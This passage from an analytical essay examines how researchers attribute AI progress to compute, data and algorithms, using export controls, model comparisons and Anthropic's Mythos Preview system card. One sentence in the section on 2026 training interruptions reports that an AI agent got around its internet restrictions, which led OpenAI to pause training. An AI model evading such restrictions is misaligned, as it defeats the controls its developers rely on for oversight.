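It also covers only pre-training, and much recent progress seems to have come later in training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives figures from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same pre-training loss, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026)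 makes the same point about OpenAI's figures, which show little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

Loss is an imperfect guide here, because pre-training data aimed at particular skills could improve them without lowering the loss on general text. But better web filtering, the kind of data progress Patel and Han tested, can't easily explain a 15-point rise with no change in loss.

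### The argument that algorithmic progress is mostly data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge had proposed almost the same experiment in August 2025. He suggested training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on data from each of those years, with compute held fixed, and said he would bet heavily that the datasets mattered more than the recipes.

Millidge argued that forecasters should divide progress into compute, algorithms and data, because most of what they call algorithmic progress is better data. His main example was Alibaba's Qwen3, which he said has practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributed this almost entirely to Alibaba using more data, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code, and aiming it at the skills that benchmarks measure.

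Millidge admitted that he had no detailed evidence. The Qwen3 comparison does not isolate data quality, because Qwen3's developers also used much more text, which takes more compute for a model of the same size. He made exceptions for some algorithms, especially the methods that got reinforcement learning to work, although he thought those depended heavily on data too.

In the forum discussion *most algorithmic progress is data progress*, the person who shared the essay cited the MIT ablation study in support. Commenters pointed out that the study attributes most of the measured gain to algorithms that improve with scale, and one added that it measures loss, while better data is more likely to show up in task performance. A co-author of the study agreed that its results do not show that data made all the difference, and the person who had cited it withdrew the claim. The study therefore doesn't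 count for or against Millidge's view of benchmark scores.

Another reply accepted that most algorithmic progress is data progress but said that it "still counts". That is fair if the question is whether models will keep improving, since developers can buy new data as they buy new chips. The distinction matters more for predicting what would slow progress. The person who shared the essay expected progress to slow once developers run out of data between 2028 and 2031, but a commenter replied that developers were already making their own data.

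Patel had also taken a position before the experiment. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (June 2026), he argued that data is the real driver of progress because developers of open models catch up within months. He wrote that they can copy data by collecting a leading model's answers, but can't copy its training tricks that way. Quick catch-up is weak evidence for his claim, since open developers also publish their methods and buy more chips.

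Patel and Han's result supports Millidge's bet for small models and web text. It doesn't test his explanation of Qwen3, which relies on the synthetic, targeted data that they left out. His essay suggests a way to test it, because he expects Llama 2 to beat Qwen3 on knowledge that nobody trains for, such as obscure forum posts from 2008. Researchers could use the same recipe and equal compute to train one model on old data and another on new data. If the model trained on new data did better on benchmark skills but worse on this kind of obscure knowledge, the gain would have come from aiming the data at the tests. If it did better on both, the new data would have made the model better in general.

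## Natural experiments

Patel and Han used models tiny enough to train with every combination of recipe and data. At the frontier, only the developers can afford such experiments, so outsiders have to compare models whose compute the developers chose. Those choices can depend on how good a developer's algorithms are, which is the selection bias Whitfill described. One remedy he suggests is to find something that changes how much compute developers use without changing the quality of their algorithms.

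An event outside the developers' control could do this. A researcher can treat it as a natural experiment on a driver if it meets three conditions:

- Relevance: the event changes the driver by a substantial amount.
- Independence: the event happened for reasons unrelated to the other causes of performance.
- Exclusion: the event affects performance only through that driver.

Data on the driver can establish relevance. Independence and exclusion usually depend on knowing why the event happened and how people reacted to it.

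### Instruments and difference-in-differences

Suppose a factory fire delays chip deliveries to some developers, and only the delivery schedule determines which ones. The affected developers train their next models with about a third as much compute as the others, a difference of 0.5 on a log10 scale. Their models score 3 points lower on average. A researcher can use the fire as an instrument by dividing the difference in scores by the difference in compute, which gives 3 / 0.5, or 6 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

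The estimate becomes unreliable if the event barely changes compute. If the fire had cut compute by only 10%, or 0.046 on the base-10 log scale, a chance gap of half a point between the groups would look like an effect of 11 points per tenfold change in compute.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how readily AI companies substitute compute for researchers when wages rise relative to the price of compute. If researchers become more productive, their wages and compute use may both rise, which would bias a simple regression. The paper therefore uses local wages for skilled workers as an instrument for the wages that AI companies pay. The exclusion restriction would fail if high-wage cities also attract researchers who make better use of compute. The outcome is compute per researcher, so the study doesn't measure how compute affects model performance.

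Difference-in-differences compares groups that were unequal before an event. The researcher measures how much each group changed and subtracts one change from the other. In this invented example, one of two groups of developers loses access to advanced chips.

| Group (invented) | Score before | Score two years later | Change in score | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 100 | 116 | +16 | 10× |
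| Unrestricted | 110 | 134 | +24 | 100× |

The restricted group gained 8 fewer points, and its compute grew by one fewer factor of ten. Dividing the first difference by the second gives an effect of 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

This calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have gained 24 points without the restriction. If the restricted group was already improving more slowly and would have gained only 20, the restriction reduced its gain by 4 points, half the original estimate. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved in parallel before the event, but the groups could still have diverged afterwards for some other reason.

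Trends that are parallel on one scale may not be parallel on another. If one group's time horizon goes from 10 minutes to 20 and the other's from 30 to 60, both have doubled, so the restriction appears to have had no effect on a log scale. Measured in minutes, however, the first group has fallen 20 minutes further behind.

A placebo test, which repeats an analysis on dates when nothing happened, can reveal when a rising trend has produced a false effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied how much code a company's programmers produced around the dates of new model releases. It ran the same analysis on August 2025, when no model came out, and found an effect as large as the ones for real releases. The company's use of AI was rising throughout, so the method had picked up that trend. Studies that find a change in AI progress after some event should include the same test.

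### Chip export controls

American restrictions on chip exports to China are the most obvious candidate for a natural experiment on compute. A government imposed them, they apply to one group of developers, and their dates are known, but they changed repeatedly. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) give most of their history.

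| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August to October 2022 | The US bars exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 |
| October 2023 | The ban extends to the A800 and H800, slower versions that China could still buy |
| December 2024 | New limits cover high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools |
| April 2025 | The US restricts the H20, a still weaker chip for the Chinese market |
| Later | The US approves sales of the H200 to selected customers |

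The export controls clearly affected chip sales. The restriction on the H20 alone led Nvidia to write off billions of dollars of inventory. The reduction in compute available to Chinese developers is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many chips they would otherwise have bought.

China's own chips give some idea of the shortage. Nvidia has 73 times as much high-bandwidth memory available as Huawei in 2026, according to Epoch AI, which expects the gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek found Huawei's best chip performs 60% as well as an H100. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center.

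But 81,000 H100-equivalents is enough for a large training run. At 40% utilization, they could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in three months, around ten times the usual estimate for GPT-4. Huawei's chips would probably do worse because their software is less reliable. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* similarly argues that China has enough chips to match the largest American training runs of about 100,000 GPUs, despite having far fewer in total. If so, the controls may have reduced the compute for experiments and serving customers more than the compute for final training runs, which is what researchers usually record.

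Chinese developers also have ways around the controls. They can buy chips before a rule takes effect, which raises compute in the "before" period and delays the shortage. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* points to a black market in chips and companies that use computers in other countries. Both make the controls less relevant as an instrument and distort the compute figures that a researcher would divide by.

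*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that the controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive, particularly if they used smuggled chips. It concludes that secrecy had little effect on coverage because its database consistently covered between 10% and 20% of Chinese capacity. But if coverage rose from 10% to 20%, the recorded compute would double without any new chips.

Independence is doubtful too. The US introduced the controls partly in response to China's progress in AI, which it wanted to slow. Other events also affected the two countries differently at about the same time. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 controls, and that alone could have changed how fast American and Chinese companies invested in language models.

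### How Chinese developers responded

Exclusion is the hardest condition for export controls to meet, because developers who lose access to chips may change their methods. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study. It measures how often developers on the code-sharing site GitHub copied ("forked") projects related to language models. It compares the week before each of four American policy announcements with the surrounding weeks, and also uses unrelated projects as a comparison.

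Weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 in the Chinese group and 0.012 in the American one. Jin and colleagues interpret this as a shift toward open models that Chinese developers can run and modify themselves.

This result is hard to trust because of how the study assigned forks to countries. GitHub's records did not include each user's location, so the study used the time of day, counting forks made in the first 18 hours as Chinese and those made in the last six as American. If the hours are in UTC, which GitHub normally uses, the Chinese group includes the whole European working day and the American morning. A group that covers three times as many hours would also tend to show larger changes in the number of forks. DeepSeek also released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 announcement, and that release could have increased interest in open models regardless of any export rule.

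Jin and colleagues also found that China gained on the US in papers about compute efficiency, compression and running models on small devices. This may reflect a real change in priorities, but they compared the number of papers on these topics, not their share of each country's AI papers. Suppose a tenth of each country's AI papers concern efficiency. If China goes from 1,000 AI papers to 2,000 while the US stays at 1,000, China gains 100 efficiency papers with no change in emphasis. Chinese AI publishing grew quickly in this period, which probably explains some of the increase.

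There is better evidence that particular companies adapted. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, and *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes how Tencent, a Chinese technology company, used software and modelling techniques to train a large model on H20s. Brookings argues that scarcity caused such innovation. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) replies that American companies make their models more efficient too, and that scarcity can also hold back research. RAND's limited objection seems right, because a few efficient Chinese models aren't enough to show whether Chinese algorithms improved faster than they would have with more chips.

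If scarcity changed the direction of research, the natural experiment would measure compute's total effect instead of its direct effect. But if the change came from government support for open models, that part of the response isn't an effect of compute. Both explanations are plausible because Chinese policy encouraged open-source development before the controls.

Chinese developers can also use American work by distilling American models or, as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out, by building on open models that American companies trained on the restricted chips. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) say they believe that Surge, an American data company, sells reinforcement-learning material to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. In the invented example, if the restricted group recovered 5 of its 8 lost points by copying the other group,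 the estimated effect of compute would drop from 8 points to 3, even though its true effect had not changed.

### What the Chinese lag can tell us

Chinese models were a few months behind the frontier in 2025. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models gives a rough date when the frontier reached a given ECI score. By that measure, DeepSeek-R1 was about two months behind when it came out in January, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B was about four months behind in July. Kimi K2, which did not reason at length, was about seven months behind. Epoch AI estimates its score at 140.4, with a range of 136.4 to 142.4, so its lag could have been 6 to 11 months.

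To conclude from a lag of a few months that compute matters little, we would need to know what the lag would have been without the controls. Comparing Chinese models with the frontier also mixes the effect of being Chinese with that of being smaller and open. OpenAI's own open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 139.6 in August 2025, slightly below Kimi K2, although OpenAI had full access to American chips. OpenAI may not have put its best methods into an open model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the controls either.

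*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) applies difference-in-differences to many firms, so an accident that affects one firm matters less than an accident that affects one country in a two-country comparison. The paper studies financial results, though, and the same design would be difficult to use for AI performance because only a handful of Chinese companies train leading models.

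The later policy changes may provide a better test. If Chinese developers receive many H200s, their compute should rise sharply. A researcher could now use the model to predict how much their scores will rise and after what delay, and record the prediction before seeing the results. The test would still need delivery figures, because permission to sell chips doesn't show how many arrived.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

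People also use the term "natural experiment" for comparisons that involve no outside event. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* applies it to eight Llama 3 models that Meta released over eight months in 2024. Meta chose how to train each one, so this is a matched comparison, in which researchers find models that differ in one driver and hope they are alike in the others. Matched comparisons can be useful, but no outside event makes the driver independent of a developer's other choices.

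The same essay fitted a curve to the Llama models' compute and test scores, then used it to predict the scores of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. GPT-4.5 did about as well as predicted, or better. Many users still found it disappointing, although OpenAI had trained it with about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. The essay argues that it seemed weak because people compared it with the several improved models OpenAI had released since GPT-4.

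This is reasonable evidence that more pre-training still helped, but it doesn't isolate the effect of compute. The essay's second calculation starts from GPT-4 and assumes that software improved fourfold a year for two years. That multiplies the tenfold rise in compute by another 16, so software accounts for 55% of the predicted gain in log effective compute. The training system changed too. OpenAI's chief system architect, quoted in *GPT-4.5*, said the company could not have trained the model with exactly the same system as GPT-4 and had to spread the work across several groups of machines.

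GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, including coding, probably with less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains this with rough figures. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million in pre-training and $2 million in post-training, new reasoning methods could match its performance with $20 million in pre-training and the same $2 million in post-training, about a ninth of the total cost. OpenAI could then spend somewhat more on post-training and get a better model for less than GPT-4.5 cost.

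OpenAI used less pre-training because it had found a better use for its resources, which is the kind of selection that Whitfill describes. Commercial pressure also mattered, since scaling the new methods up on a larger model would have taken more time and more experiments. Someone who compared only the two models' compute and scores would be treating OpenAI's choice as random, and might wrongly conclude that extra compute makes models worse.

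A chip shortage also contributed, and it comes closer to being an outside event. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size GPT-5 would have needed to continue the old pattern, would have occupied around half of them for three months. But OpenAI could respond to the shortage with a smaller run only because it had better post-training, so this case doesn't separate the effect of the shortage from that of better algorithms.

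The pair refutes the strong claim that a developer has to use more compute in each final training run to make a better model, but not the claim that total compute drove progress. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Developing GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute overall, including the experiments that led to it.

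### Models that may share a base

If several models started from the same pre-trained network, differences in pre-training could not explain why the later ones were better. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all started from GPT-4o. They conclude that post-training and reinforcement learning alone drove 18 months of gains.

They state this as fact without giving a source. Anthropic's Kaplan cited figures that put GPT-4o and o1 at about the same pre-training loss, which is consistent with the claim for o1. But two separately trained networks could also have the same loss, and the figures don't cover o3 or GPT-5.

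Even if the models shared a base, not all of their earlier training would be the same. Kourabi and Patel themselves describe OpenAI feeding new data back into "mid-training", a stage between pre-training and post-training. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. In that case, some of o3's ability would come from GPT-4.5's much larger pre-training run, even if o3 started from GPT-4o.

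If the report is right and no such distillation took place, the comparison would support the conclusion that these gains did not require a bigger pre-training run. It could not separate the effects of reinforcement-learning compute, new training tasks and longer answers, because all three changed together. It also wouldn't show how much better the models might have been with a stronger base.

### The same compute five years apart

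Another way to match models is to compare an old one and a new one with the same training compute. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI says that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, used the same amount but did much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

OpenAI's own figures support the match. The company reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours and that gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times fewer, or roughly 210,000. At 40% utilization, 210,000 H100-hours comes to 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

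Epoch AI turned the gap in scores into a rate by using earlier GPT models to relate pre-training compute to MMLU scores, then estimating how much compute the old methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. It estimated software progress of about 2- to 5-fold a year, or between 37-fold and 4,300-fold in total over a little more than five years.

Distillation could plausibly account for most of this estimate. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* says the company trained the models with "large-scale distillation and reinforcement learning". The compute figure leaves out the larger models that produced the training material. If distillation gave gpt-oss-20b the same 33-fold advantage that DistilBERT had, removing it would leave software progress of 1.02-fold to 2.5-fold a year. The real advantage may have been larger or smaller.

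Whether to remove distillation from an estimate depends on the question. An estimate of how quickly others can catch up should include it, but distillation can't explain how the best models got ahead.

The choice of test also favours the newer model. OpenAI says it trained the gpt-oss models with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, which overlaps heavily with MMLU, a test that did not exist when it trained GPT-3. gpt-oss-20b can also reason before it answers, so the two models used different amounts of inference compute despite having equal training compute. A fairer comparison would limit the length of gpt-oss-20b's answers and use tests that OpenAI was not targeting when it trained either model.

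Comparing many models reduces the influence of any one pair. In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues grouped models by training compute and measured how quickly capability rose within each group. The median rise was about 0.4 units a year, which implies software progress of about 11-fold a year if we use their usual value for the effect of compute on capability. Using more pairs doesn't remove the effects of distillation or targeted data, though, because later models generally had more of both.

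### Interruptions in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some of their training. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September, reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models the company planned to deploy. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions.

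These interruptions have known dates, but the models' own behaviour led to them, so the developers with the most capable models may have been the most likely to pause. The companies also strengthened their security and changed how they trained models, which could affect performance separately from the lost training time. The pauses covered only some kinds of work. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so there is no sign that its overall compute budget shrank.

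A two-week pause would be too short to detect even if it stopped all progress. At 14 ECI points a year, it would reduce the expected gain by about half a point, while the uncertainty range for Kimi K2's score is six points wide. Progress would have to stop completely for 11 weeks to produce a shortfall of three points. Claude Fable 5.2's record score in November is therefore not evidence that the pauses had no effect. A pause might also delay a model's release without lowering its score, so a study should measure when developers reach a given score and compare those that paused with those that didn't.

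Interruptions to AI access come closer to natural experiments, because governments have caused some of them with little warning. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes how Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 to estimate how losing access affected programmers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a larger interruption in 2026, when the US government required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate users by nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. It restored international access to the more widely used one on 1 July.

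The interruption could help test whether AI tools speed up AI research. A researcher could compare laboratories that relied on the disabled models with laboratories that used other tools, before, during and after the interruption. Many of the affected laboratories probably switched to a competitor's model, which would make the loss smaller than it seems. The researcher would also have to measure an outcome that responds within weeks, such as the number of experiments completed, and would still need separate evidence of how much those experiments improve later models.

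## Developers' own accounts of what caused a gain

Outsiders can see when a developer releases a model and how well it scores, but not how long the developer's researchers took to find each improvement or what helped them. This makes it especially hard to check whether AI tools have sped up AI development. The evidence is in experiment logs, internal messages and the memories of staff, and the public usually gets only the developer's summary.

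Historians and political scientists use such evidence in process tracing, a method for explaining single events that have no comparison group. The investigator lists the possible causes, works out what traces each would have left, and looks for them. Failing to find a trace rules out any cause that must have left it, and finding a trace confirms a cause if no other could have left it. Most traces are less conclusive. For example, a dated message might prove that a researcher thought of a new training method before the company had a capable model. That would rule out the model as the source of the idea, but the model could still have written the code that made it work.

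### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

The most detailed public example is in the system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Under Anthropic's safety policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Only acceleration caused by AI counts, so speeding up by hiring people or buying chips would not cross the threshold.

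To look for acceleration, Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It fitted one line to its earlier record-setting models and another to its later ones, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It repeated this with the lines meeting at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the card, lists the results.

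| Model where the lines meet | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratio varies so much because the later line may cover only a few months. Suppose the old trend is 15 points a year, and a new model scores 8.5 points higher than one released two months earlier. The later slope is then 51 points a year, for a ratio of 3.4. If the later line starts five months before the release instead, the same jump gives a ratio of about 2. If the company had released the same model two months later, the first ratio would have been only 1.7. One model after the bend is also not enough to tell a single jump from a lasting change of pace.

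There probably was a jump, but its size is uncertain. Anthropic checked the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. As in a placebo test, it also recalculated the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. Anthropic describes the ratio as relatively stable in one part of the card, but concludes that the size of the bend varied significantly in these checks. It was most uncertain about which benchmarks to include, since another reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for the model, so its score had wide error bars.

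### Rival causes of the jump

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers four explanations: chance or catching up, an unusually large training run, general skills that help with long tasks, and AI tools that made researchers faster. Anthropic attributes the gain to discoveries by its human researchers. The table compares the explanations that leave fairly distinct evidence.

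| Possible cause | Trace it should leave | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries by human researchers | Records that date each idea and its first tests, and worse performance when the discovery is removed | Anthropic's interviews, without the details |
| An unusually large training run | A jump in training compute, with smaller models still on the old trend | A price about five times higher, and Claude Opus 4.7 close to the old trend |
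| AI tools that speed up research | Less time from idea to result on many projects, and later models moving further above the old trend | Interviews that count against it, and no growing lead in later models |
| Catching up with competitors | A bend in Anthropic's own trend but not in the industry's | A score close to the industry trend after conversion to the public scale |

The case for a large training run is indirect. Todd infers from the price that Mythos Preview is about five times larger than its predecessor. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, also fits this explanation. In its system card, Anthropic put it only 1.0 point above the old trend, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. If something had sped up all of Anthropic's research, we might expect both models to be well above the trend. But Opus 4.7, the smaller model, could have started from an older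 design or missed the discoveries that improved Mythos Preview.

The catching-up explanation relies on a chart by Ramez Naam, which converts Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale. Todd says the estimated score for Mythos Preview, about 161, is on trend and probably slightly too high. A commenter on Todd's essay pointed out that the chart uses Anthropic's own data and adds models from OpenAI and Google for comparison. Mythos Preview can be far ahead of Anthropic's old trend and still be on the industry's trend if Anthropic had been behind. The chart therefore doesn't refute the bend in Anthropic's trend, but it makes the bend weaker evidence that AI progress as a whole sped up.

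Todd thought the most plausible explanations were a large training run and either chance or catching up. Neither rules out Anthropic's explanation, since its researchers could have made a discovery that the company then used in a much larger run. Anthropic only had to show that AI tools had not doubled the pace of progress, so it did not need to separate its researchers' contribution from that of compute, and the card leaves open what drove the gain.

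### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic interviewed the people who had worked on the advances it could identify, and they confirmed that they had not had significant help from the AI models available at the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least support publicly, because the details are sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information.

Interviews can miss many small savings, even though the people behind a well-known discovery probably remember who had the idea and whether a model contributed to it. If AI tools shorten every step of a year-long project by a fifth, the project takes less than ten months, a speedup of 1.25 times, but nobody can point to a step where AI made the difference. Researchers could honestly say that the discovery was theirs and still have made it two months sooner because of AI. An effect large enough to cross Anthropic's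 threshold would be harder to overlook, since AI would have to halve the time of a typical step. The interviews are therefore better evidence against a twofold effect than against a smaller one.

People also have reasons to give a particular answer. Researchers may want credit for their work. If Anthropic found a twofold effect, it would have to treat the risks of automated research as applying to its models. But it also sells AI tools to programmers and benefits when people believe those tools save a lot of time. We can't tell whether these interests affected the answers or, if they did, which mattered more.

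Anthropic's second reason is that Mythos Preview's own contribution would appear in the slope only through later models. Earlier models could have helped build Mythos Preview, so even if AI had caused the bend, Anthropic argues, the model responsible would be an earlier one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that this should be more worrying, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause a larger one. The objection seems right, because the delay explains why the slope can't measure Mythos Preview's contribution but isn't a reason to expect that contribution to be small.

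Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. In each case, the contribution was real but smaller than people first thought, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it checked mainly positive claims. This makes downward corrections more likely, because checking those claims could not reveal contributions that nobody had noticed.

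Its remaining reason was that faster staff don't produce equally faster progress, since researchers still need compute to test their ideas. For the threshold as a whole, Anthropic gave the most weight to everyday use, where the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. The official in charge of the safety policy based this judgment on talking to employees and watching their work. In a separate survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it.

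### The twofold test in later models

If AI tools had permanently sped up Anthropic's research, later models should have moved further and further above the old trend. In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for acceleration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, was published in September. It reports that Mythos 5.1 was above the old trend by about the same margin as other recent models of its class. Anthropic concluded that the jump at Mythos Preview was probably a "one-time event" that raised the trend line without making it steeper.

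This fits a large training run or a single discovery better than a feedback loop, but five months is a short time to test that. The old trend of 15 points a year adds about 6 points in five months, and double that pace would add about 12. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, with a 95% interval from 158.2 to 169.0, so even a score six points higher would have been inside the interval. Some of the error is probably shared with earlier models, which makes the comparison more precise than the interval suggests, but the index could still easily miss a moderate acceleration.

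AI can also contribute to progress without changing the trend. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic argued that if overall progress had not sped up, it could be reasonably sure that AI had not sped it up either. By August it had concluded that its internal use of recent models was a key factor in maintaining its pace of progress, and it repeats this in the September card. If so, progress would have slowed without AI. Suppose ideas had become harder to find, and the pace would otherwise have halved. Progress would then have been twice as fast as it would have been without AI, while the trend stayed straight. A comparison with the past can't detect this, so anyone applying the twofold test has to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without AI.

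Anthropic has other measures of acceleration inside the company, but it redacted many of them from its public reports. It says these measures show no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI, though they lag and might miss very recent changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reaches the same conclusion. Anthropic considers Opus 5.5 at least as good at AI research as Mythos 5.1, but far from able to replace the company's researchers.

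Outside reviewers can check part of this. On 8 May 2026, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. That report predated Mythos Preview, so the review could not establish what caused the later bend. METR also assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release, and Anthropic published the findings in the September card. METR used information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores and an interview with an employee, and ran a few tests of its own. The model did very well at speeding up the training of a small language model, where it could measure its success at every step, but was below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual arguments. METR suspected that these skills were not enough to fully automate AI research or drastically accelerate it, but did not estimate the size of the speedup.

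METR (2026) asked separately whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic from now on and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Only the earlier acceleration can explain why the new model is better. METR did the work without pay and wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit. Anthropic's card describes METR's findings as consistent with its own. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes guidance on measuring how much automation accelerates progress inside a company, which could eventually make developers' accounts easier to compare.

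### AI-written code and AI-led work

Developers also report how much of their code AI writes, or how much of their research it leads. These shares are easier to count than acceleration, but they don't measure how much faster the work gets done. For example, iXBT reported in 2026 that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of short research tasks on their own. If short tasks had taken up 10% of staff time, handing over 46% of them would make the staff only about 1.05 times as fast.

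Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the general relationship. If a fraction f of the original working time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes half the work four times faster, a job that took 100 hours now takes 62.5, with 50 for the unchanged half and 12.5 for the other. The whole job is 1.6 times faster. Even if AI did its half instantly, the job would be only twice as fast.

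The fraction f refers to time spent before AI arrived, and it can be very different from the share of code that AI writes. If researchers spent 20% of their time writing code and AI now writes 90% of it instantly, they are about 1.2 times faster. The speedup may be smaller if they have to check the code, or if programming was not what delayed their projects.

The share of programs that AI writes can rise without any speedup. If a team writes 100 programs a week by hand, then starts asking AI for another 400 that draw quick charts nobody would have bothered to make before, AI now writes 80% of the team's programs, but the original 100 take as long as ever. The share of research that AI leads has the same problem, and someone also has to decide what counts as leading.

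Amdahl's law can also understate the effect of AI, because it assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. Todd notes that researchers could gain more by switching to projects that need a lot of basic engineering, which AI does well. Redwood Research therefore suggests asking how much faster all the staff would have to work, without any AI, for the company to be as productive as it is now. The answer covers meetings, planning and thinking as well as programming, so it comes closer to what matters for the pace of research.

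### From faster staff to faster progress

Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than they would be with no AI. The geometric mean of their answers was about fourfold. Anthropic estimated that this gain would speed up overall progress by less than twofold, and that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of roughly 40-fold.

Redwood Research did the same conversion with a published formula. If staff work L times as fast and the compute for experiments stays the same, research speeds up by a factor of L^0.55. The exponent is below 1 because extra labour is less useful without extra compute. Redwood Research also assumes that algorithms supply two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs the other third, which faster staff don't affect. This gives

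speedup of progress = 2/3 × L^0.55 + 1/3

Speeding up staff fourfold makes progress about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress takes only a 5.3-fold speedup. Redwood Research is unsure of the exponent and considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the results of Redwood's formula for that range and for 0.25, roughly the value at which the formula reproduces Anthropic's 40-fold estimate.

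| Exponent on labour | Progress if staff are 1.6× as fast | Progress if staff are 4× as fast | Staff speedup needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.08× | 1.28× | 39× |
| 0.3 | 1.10× | 1.34× | 21× |
| 0.55 | 1.20× | 1.76× | 5.3× |
| 0.7 | 1.26× | 2.09× | 3.7× |

At an exponent of 0.7, a true fourfold speedup would exceed Anthropic's threshold. In the main model by Whitfill and colleagues, experimental compute alone limits algorithmic research, so the exponent is zero and faster staff would make no difference. The argument over whether AI has doubled progress therefore depends on the same unsettled question as the effect of a compute slowdown.

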